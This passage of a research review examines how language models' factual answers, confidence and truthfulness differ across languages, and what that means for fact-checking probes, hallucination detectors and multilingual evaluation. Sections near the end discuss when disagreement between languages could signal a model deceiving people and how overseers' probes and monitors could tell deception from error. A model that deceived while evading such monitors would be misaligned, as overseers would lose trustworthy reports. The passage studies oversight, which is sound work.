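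Ifergan and colleagues later confirmed on many more facts that edits often fail to spread, especially between languages written in different scripts. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) examines why. Sometimes an edit hardly changes the model's representation of the fact in the other language. At other times it changes the representation, but in a different direction from the one an edit made in that language would need. The second problem persisted across languages even when the researchers chose the best layer to edit for each fact.

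Making a model's representations more similar across languages helped edits spread between them, but it didn't consistently make the edits succeed and could affect the model's performance on other tasks. These findings apply to one family of editing methods. For now, a developer who corrects a false claim about somebody in English has to check the correction in every other language the model supports.

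### Can training for agreement spread errors?

Training with the DCO formula can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose the right year is 1992, and the model gives it a probability of 80% in Hindi but only 10% in English, with the rest going to 1986 in each language. Multiplying each year's probabilities across the two languages gives 0.08 for 1992 and 0.18 for 1986. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give 1986 a probability of 69% in both languages after training, so the model's answers agree but the wrong year is now the more likely answer even in Hindi.

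PolyFact gives some idea of how often training creates agreement on errors. DCO increased the share of facts on which OLMo gave the same wrong answer in all 12 languages from 1.5% to 4.1%. New shared errors made up over a third of the added agreement across all languages in OLMo and about a sixth in Qwen. The share of facts that the models got right in all 12 languages grew by more, and an answer they gave in every language was slightly more likely to be right after DCO than before. Reinforcement learning didn't increase the number of shared errors, presumably because its reward depends on the correct answer.

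Training for agreement did the clearest damage when *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* paired English with Swahili and Yoruba, languages in which most of the models were close to guessing. The paper varied the weights β to protect one language's answers while the other's changed.

| Languages | Protected language | RankC | English accuracy (points) | Swahili or Yoruba accuracy (points) |
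|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Swahili | Neither | +0.10 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English and Swahili | Swahili | +0.10 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| English and Swahili | English | +0.07 | About 0 | +4.2 |
| English and Yoruba | Neither | +0.11 | −15.9 | −1.2 |
| English and Yoruba | Yoruba | +0.10 | −20.0 | −1.2 |
| English and Yoruba | English | +0.06 | +3.0 | +1.4 |

After training with equal weights, the model's answers in English and Yoruba agreed more but were less accurate in both languages. Errors spread from Yoruba into English. Weights that protected English avoided the loss of accuracy but produced about half the gain in agreement, so a developer who chose the weights only by RankC, the agreement score, would have picked one of the settings that reduced accuracy.

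Protecting English looks safe partly because the test questions were translated from English, and English was the models' strongest language on them. On local questions from MultiLoKo, most models did worse in English than in the local language, so using English as the standard would favour the weaker set of answers. Using all languages as the standard might not help either, because a fact known in only one or two of them could be replaced by a wrong answer shared by the rest. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* warns that strict consistency could erase legitimate differences between cultures, but it doesn't measure whether this happened.

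Even a reward based on correct answers can favour English. PolyFact's answers come from Wikidata, which often lists the English name of a person or company in other languages. In languages with Latin script, reinforcement learning fixed some replies that gave the right answer in English instead of the language of the question, but it introduced nearly as many new errors of this kind.

Researchers could use ECLeKTic to test whether agreement training erases local knowledge. They would ask the model each question in its source language before and after the training, and count the facts it no longer gets right.

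## What does disagreement between languages mean for honesty and oversight?

If a model gives 1992 as Kreeda Bharti's founding year in Hindi and 1986 in Hebrew, at least one of the answers is false. The model may simply be mistaken. It may also be overconfident, if it gives the wrong year as if it were well established. Or it may be deceptive, if it has the right year available and gives a wrong one to mislead.

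If a question has a single right answer, a model that gives conflicting answers in different languages must be wrong in at least one of them. Who invented radio is arguably not such a question. Disagreement doesn't prove that the model was overconfident, because the answers alone don't show how sure it was. It is also poor evidence of deception, since sparse training text and unfamiliar spellings produce the same pattern. Agreement doesn't rule out error, overconfidence or deception, because a model could repeat the same misconception or deliberate falsehood in every language.

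Errors of the first kind don't always increase outside English. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested 12 models in English, Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, using professional translations of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Truthfulness differed less between languages than the researchers expected, even though very little text exists in Basque. The results also cast doubt on earlier claims that truthfulness depends on model size. But the English answers were more detailed. A vague answer can avoid a misconception without giving the fact somebody asked for, so in a language the model handles poorly, this test is easier to pass than one that asks for a specific fact, such as a founding date.

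### Confidence outside English

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested this on a human-translated version of MMLU in 15 languages, using eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence, and measured:

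Calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × difference between average confidence and accuracy in the bin)

They also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give 50%.

| Model family | Calibration error, English (%) | Calibration error, other languages (%) | AUROC, English (%) | AUROC, other languages (%) |
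|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 66.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 71.1 | 57.4 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 73.8 | 63.7 |
| OLMo 3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

AUROC is lower outside English in every family, so a model's confidence is a weaker guide to which of its answers are right.

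Some of the calibration errors look too high, though. Llama 3's is 41.9% in Chinese, where its confidence had almost no relation to whether it was right (an AUROC of 51%). Its accuracy there was 23.1%, and the average squared difference between its confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) was 0.196. Together, these figures imply that confidence and accuracy were about 13 points apart, not 42. The calculation may have given nearly empty bins as much weight as full ones. The AUROC columns are therefore the safer evidence.

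Poorly calibrated models can be underconfident or overconfident. In one set of tests across all the languages, Llama 3 averaged 36% confidence and 43% accuracy, so it was underconfident overall. Aya averaged 77% confidence and 49% accuracy, and it was overconfident in English too. Aya's developers focused on covering many languages, so broad coverage evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration.

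Training on more languages may still help. Qwen 3's training text covers 119 languages, while Qwen 2.5's covers 29. The gap in calibration error between English and other languages is 1.6 points for Qwen 3 and 5.5 for Qwen 2.5. Qwen 3's confidence outside English is therefore closer to the right level on average, but it still separates right answers from wrong ones less well than in English, and this gap, measured by AUROC, is slightly larger than Qwen 2.5's.

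More parameters made little difference. Llama 3.1 70B averaged an AUROC of 65% across languages, against 64% for the small Llama model, and its calibration error was no lower. But when Zhou and colleagues calculated confidence from intermediate layers chosen separately for each language, AUROC rose to 73% in the small model and 79% in the large one. The larger model seems to contain better information about its own reliability, but much of it is missing from its final probabilities.

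Llama 3's confidence is also less well calibrated in other languages than in English when it answers open questions. On MKQA, a multilingual set of factual questions, its calibration error averaged 18% in English and 35% in other languages across four ways of measuring confidence. One of the four uses the model's own rating of its confidence from 1 to 9, which is the kind of confidence a user can see. With that method, the error was 27% in English and 41% in other languages.

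Some systems answer most questions with a small model and send the low-confidence ones to a larger model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier studies of poor calibration outside English as a reason to doubt that confidence can guide this choice in every language. With a model like Llama 3, a cutoff chosen on English answers would probably send too many questions in other languages to the larger model, including some that the small model had answered correctly.

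### Admitting that something is wrong

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, asked models questions with a false premise, such as when Google released ChatGPT. A good reply points out that OpenAI released it. These are the percentages of such questions that two sizes of Qwen 2.5 handled correctly, with and without a hint that the premise might be false:

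| Language | 7B | 7B with hint | 72B | 72B with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31 | 42 | 59 | 72 |
| Chinese | 36 | 46 | 61 | 71 |
| Vietnamese | 20 | 44 | 62 | 68 |
| Indonesian | 22 | 38 | 59 | 73 |
| Thai | 20 | 33 | 55 | 67 |
| Malay | 19 | 37 | 56 | 73 |
| Khmer | 8 | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Lao | 1 | 2 | 31 | 38 |

Judging from the percentages, the test had only about 147 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Even so, the larger model does about equally well in six of the languages, while the smaller one does clearly best in English and Chinese. In Khmer and Lao, the larger model scores much higher than the smaller one, but still little more than half its own English score.

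The hint raised the scores in every language, so both models could recognise more false premises than they pointed out unprompted. The figures don't show whether the hint also made the models reject questions with true premises. They are only indirect evidence of whether models admit ignorance, because a model has to know who released ChatGPT to correct the premise. A more direct test would be to ask about facts the model doesn't know and count how often it declines to answer in each language.

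### Truths that a model encodes but does not report

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's verdict on a claim depends on the claim's language. Eight open models were given 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. Each prompt asked for the word TRUE or FALSE, and the score was the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE. AUROC is the chance that a true claim gets a higher score than a false one.

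All the claims in the study come from 18 sentence templates in BMLAMA, and 573 of them state that two places are twin cities, although the paper describes the claims as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. The study is therefore better evidence about plain facts, such as whether Colorado borders Wyoming, than about the rumours people take to a fact-checker.

Its main measure of agreement has a direction:

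Directional consistency = claims judged correctly in both English and the other language ÷ claims judged correctly in English

This is Goldman and colleagues' transfer score with English always as the source language. A model gets no credit for giving the same wrong verdict in both languages. But with only two possible verdicts, a model that guessed at random in the other language would still score about 50%. The last column of the table allows for this with the same accuracy correction used for the models tested on KLAR.

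| Model | AUROC, English (%) | AUROC, other languages (%) | Directional consistency (%) | Agreement beyond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.7 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.9 | 86.5 | 89.5 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.4 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 0.19 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 88.8 | 86.6 | 88.3 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.8 | 83.8 | 87.9 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86.0 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 0.41 |
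| Qwen 2.5 32B | 88.5 | 87.9 | 90.3 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 87.5 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 0.53 |

In the Llama and Mistral families, the larger model is far more consistent across languages, although its English scores are only slightly higher. In the Gemma family, the larger model is less consistent. A large model can also do poorly in some languages. DeepSeek 67B, for example, has an AUROC of just 64% in Arabic.

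Users may see less consistency than Ahmad and colleagues measured. They set the cutoff between true and false separately for each language, at the median score, so that about half the claims count as true. This corrects for a model that answers FALSE to nearly everything in Turkish, for example, but someone using the model in Turkish would still get the uncorrected answers.

The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether a claim was true. For each language, they trained it on half the claims and tested it on the rest. Outside English, the probe's average AUROC was 91.0%, compared with 82.3% for the models' own verdicts. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B's verdicts on Arabic claims scored 52.3%, close to guessing, while the probe scored 87.1%.

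In English, probes also did better than verdicts, by 6.6 points on average. The table shows how much of the difference is specific to other languages.

| Model | Probe, other languages (%) | Probe's lead over verdict, other languages (points) | Probe's lead over verdict, English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.3 | 15.3 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
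| Mistral Small 24B | 93.1 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.8 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 91.1 | 7.8 | 6.8 |

In all three families, the extra loss outside English is smaller in the larger model, and in Llama it almost disappears. In English, a lead of 5 to 7 points remains and doesn't shrink consistently with model size. Averaged over the eight models, verdicts were 4.6 points worse outside English. Ahmad and colleagues attribute 2.6 of those points to weaker encoding of the facts and 2.1 to a failure to use what the model encodes (figures are rounded).

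A good probe score doesn't prove that a model knows a fact. The probe learned from 750 labelled claims and may have picked up patterns that tend to go with true claims, like the shortcut in the early version of PolyFact. The paper also reports the probe's score from its best layer, which slightly inflates the result. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the patterns probes use depend on the layer, the kind of task and the instructions in the prompt. Probes could fall to chance level when judging a claim required counting more than two items in a list, even if the facts were familiar.

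A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the models encode something they fail to use. It changed the activations at up to three layers while a model was judging a claim:

New activation = (activation − average for the claim's language) × rotation + average for English

The researchers fitted the rotation to 750 claims paired with their English versions. They used truth labels to choose the layers but not to fit the rotation. On average, the rotation removed 75% of the gap between English and the other languages, and it raised Llama 3.2 3B's Arabic AUROC from 52.3% to 84.1%. Random rotations and rotations fitted to mismatched pairs of claims both made the verdicts much worse. A rotation loses no information and adds none about whether a particular claim is true, so the later layers must have used information that was already there.

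Part of this failure may come from the format, because the instructions were in Arabic but the model had to answer with an English word. A model might connect an Arabic claim more easily with the Arabic word for "true", but the study didn't test that.

Disagreement between languages is not good evidence of deception. Deception would require the model to use the truth to choose a misleading answer, and there is no apparent reason to mislead anyone about twin cities in Arabic but not in German. The mismatch looks more like a faulty connection than a strategy, because it is largest where small models are weak and one fixed rotation corrects many claims at once.

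But a deceptive model could produce the same mismatch between probe and answer. A monitor that treats every mismatch as a lie would raise many false alarms, especially in languages the model handles poorly. To identify deception, an overseer would need to know how often mismatches occur in each language when the model has no incentive to answer falsely, then check whether they become more common when it has one.

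### Do probes carry over between languages?

If a probe trained in English worked in every language, overseers could monitor languages for which they have few labelled examples. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained probes on French answers to predict whether a model's answer was right, then used them in five other languages. On Qwen 3 8B's answers to MKQA, the French probe had an AUROC of 82% in both French and Spanish, but 73% in Polish and 70% in English. A probe trained on Polish answers would have reached about 82% in Polish, and one trained on English answers about 78% in English. Transfer therefore depended more on how close the new language was to French than on how well the model handled it.

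Xiao and colleagues found a similar loss with probes that detect false premises. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on English questions was 89% accurate in English but 79% in Khmer, even at the layer where probes transferred best. Mapping one language's activations onto another's with a linear formula removed nearly all of the loss. The pattern was much the same in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, so the larger models still needed this step.

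English-trained detectors did much worse in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters about the capitals of places such as Irion County in Texas, and trained classifiers on the models' internal signals to detect wrong answers. The table gives averages over the four models.

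| Language | Model's accuracy (%) | AUROC, detector trained in that language (%) | AUROC, detector trained in all five languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77 | 80 | 78 |
| German | 64 | 74 | 72 |
| Hindi | 32 | 70 | 68 |
| Bengali | 28 | 71 | 71 |
| Urdu | 26 | 70 | 67 |

A detector trained only on English reached about 60% in German and was close to guessing in the other three languages. *CrossHallu* (2026) found that signals of wrong answers transferred between English and Arabic in some models, such as Phi 4 Mini and Ministral, so transfer depends on the model as well as the method.

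When a detector has examples from the right language, its performance drops far less in weaker languages than the model's does. Datta and colleagues suggest that this is because judging whether an answer is right is easier than producing a right one. Even if the detector's AUROC holds steady, a weaker language is still less safe, because the model makes more mistakes for the detector to miss. For example, a detector that caught 70% of wrong answers in both English and Urdu would miss about 7 wrong answers out of every 100 answers in English and 22 in Urdu.

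Larger models did not consistently make detection easier. For Urdu questions about capitals, the best kind of detector had an AUROC of about 70% with all four models. For Bengali science questions, the AUROC rose from 52% with Mistral 7B to 69% with Mistral 24B, and from 66% with Llama 8B to 75% with Llama 70B.

### What English tests miss

In the fact-checking study, the eight models looked about equally good in English, with AUROCs from 83% to 89%, but in Arabic they ranged from 52% to 88%. Someone choosing a model for Arabic speakers based on English tests could easily have picked Llama 3.2 3B because it was cheap and nearly as accurate in English as the 70-billion-parameter model.

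English tests can also misrank models for use in other languages. On the quiz questions used by Mosolova and Seddah, Granite 4.1 30B scored 53% in English and EuroLLM 22B scored 51%, but in the other five languages Granite averaged 45% and EuroLLM 49%. English tests may also understate how well a model built for a particular language performs in that language. LLaMmlein 7B, a German model, scored 46% in German and 43% in English.

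Testing in more languages requires a person or a program to mark the answers. Kyriakou and colleagues had two native speakers per language check 50 decisions by their automated judge, a GPT-4.1 model. Its decisions matched the speakers' on 90.3% of the answers overall, but it did worse in Japanese, where nearly all its mistakes were right answers marked wrong.

Simple grading programs are also less accurate outside English. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the expected name. This rule matched human judgment in more than 95% of English cases but only about 88% of cases in other languages.

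Larger judge models won't necessarily solve the problem. The five judges that Fu and Liu found so inconsistent across languages included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They tested whether a judge gives the same ruling on the same content in different languages, so a judge with the same bias in every language would also pass. Judges without an answer key do much the same task as the models in the fact-checking study, and they probably have the same weaknesses outside English.

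### Testing by government institutes

Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies have begun to jointly test models in several languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe one such exercise, led by Singapore's institute. The participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, using harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them. An automated judge and human annotators marked whether each response was safe and relevant.

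Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Models did slightly worse even in Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of text. Invented or garbled content was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The participants concluded that the automated judge was a promising starting point but still needed human oversight, particularly for mixed responses, such as a warning followed by part of what the user asked for.

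The exercise is more useful as a trial of methods than as a ranking of languages. Most results come from a single run, few people annotated each language, and some translated prompts kept English names. The exercise also measured safe behaviour, not factual knowledge, so it can't show whether a model's factual answers in Telugu match those in English.

For a follow-up on AI agents, described by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the institutes used nine languages and two automated judges. They measured each judge's reliability like this:

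Discrepancy rate = tasks on which the human and the judge disagree ÷ tasks the human could assess

This rate may make the judges look better than they are. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their own. Having some annotators work without seeing the verdicts would show how much this matters. The formula also leaves out tasks the annotators could not assess, and these are often the hardest.

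Native speakers also need some say in what a test measures. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that in the first exercise, Kenya annotated and analyzed the Kiswahili responses but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Singapore built the tools. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. A Kenyan team that could design its own questions might look for problems that translated prompts don't reveal.

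### Disagreement as an alarm

An overseer who has no answer key can use inconsistent answers to decide where to look for errors. In the 100-question example, the large model gets 30 questions wrong in Hindi, and its English and Hindi answers differ on 35. Flagging those 35 catches 27 of the 30 wrong Hindi answers and raises 8 false alarms, where the Hindi answer was right. It misses the 3 errors where the model gives the same wrong answer in both languages.

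Now suppose the model becomes more consistent without becoming more accurate. It still gets 12 questions wrong in both languages, but for each one it now gives the same wrong answer in both. The check then flags only 26 questions and catches 18 of the 30 errors.

Convergence can also come from better transfer. If the model learned to answer correctly in Hindi every question it already answers correctly in English, only 12 of its Hindi answers would be wrong. The table compares these cases.

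| | Original model | Same wrong answers | Better transfer to Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same answer | 65 | 74 | 83 |
| Wrong Hindi answers | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Questions flagged | 35 | 26 | 17 |
| Wrong Hindi answers caught | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong Hindi answers missed | 3 | 12 | 3 |

Better transfer helps Hindi speakers, but the check now catches 75% of the remaining errors instead of 90%. If the languages come to share wrong answers instead, users gain nothing, and the share of wrong Hindi answers among the questions the check doesn't flag rises from 5% to 16%. Someone who takes agreement as a sign of truth will then be wrong more than three times as often. Training for agreement carries this risk, since DCO added shared errors in OLMo.

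A flag also doesn't show which answer to trust. Replacing every flagged Hindi answer with the English one would correct 18 errors in the original model but introduce 8 new ones. On facts from Hindi text, the result could easily be worse.

A system can instead decline to answer. In *MKA*, Duwal (2025) had models answer a question in several languages and abstain if there was too little consensus. Accuracy improved by 71.2% in Bengali and 15.5% in English compared with the same models without the method. Skipping hard questions tends to raise accuracy on the rest, so these gains are only meaningful alongside the share of questions the system answers. Abstaining may also keep a model from giving local facts that it knows in only one language.

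Disagreement between languages is a better warning of error when the answers come from partly independent sources. The answers may be less independent if the model reasons in English whatever the language of the question. If both answers depend on the same English recall, a mistake there will appear in both. Repeating a question in one language can catch answers that vary by chance, and asking it in a second language can catch some stable mistakes, but neither will catch an error that the model makes every time in every language. To catch those errors, an overseer needs evidence beyond the model's answers, such as the original source. A probe might also help, but only if the error arises after the model has encoded the truth.
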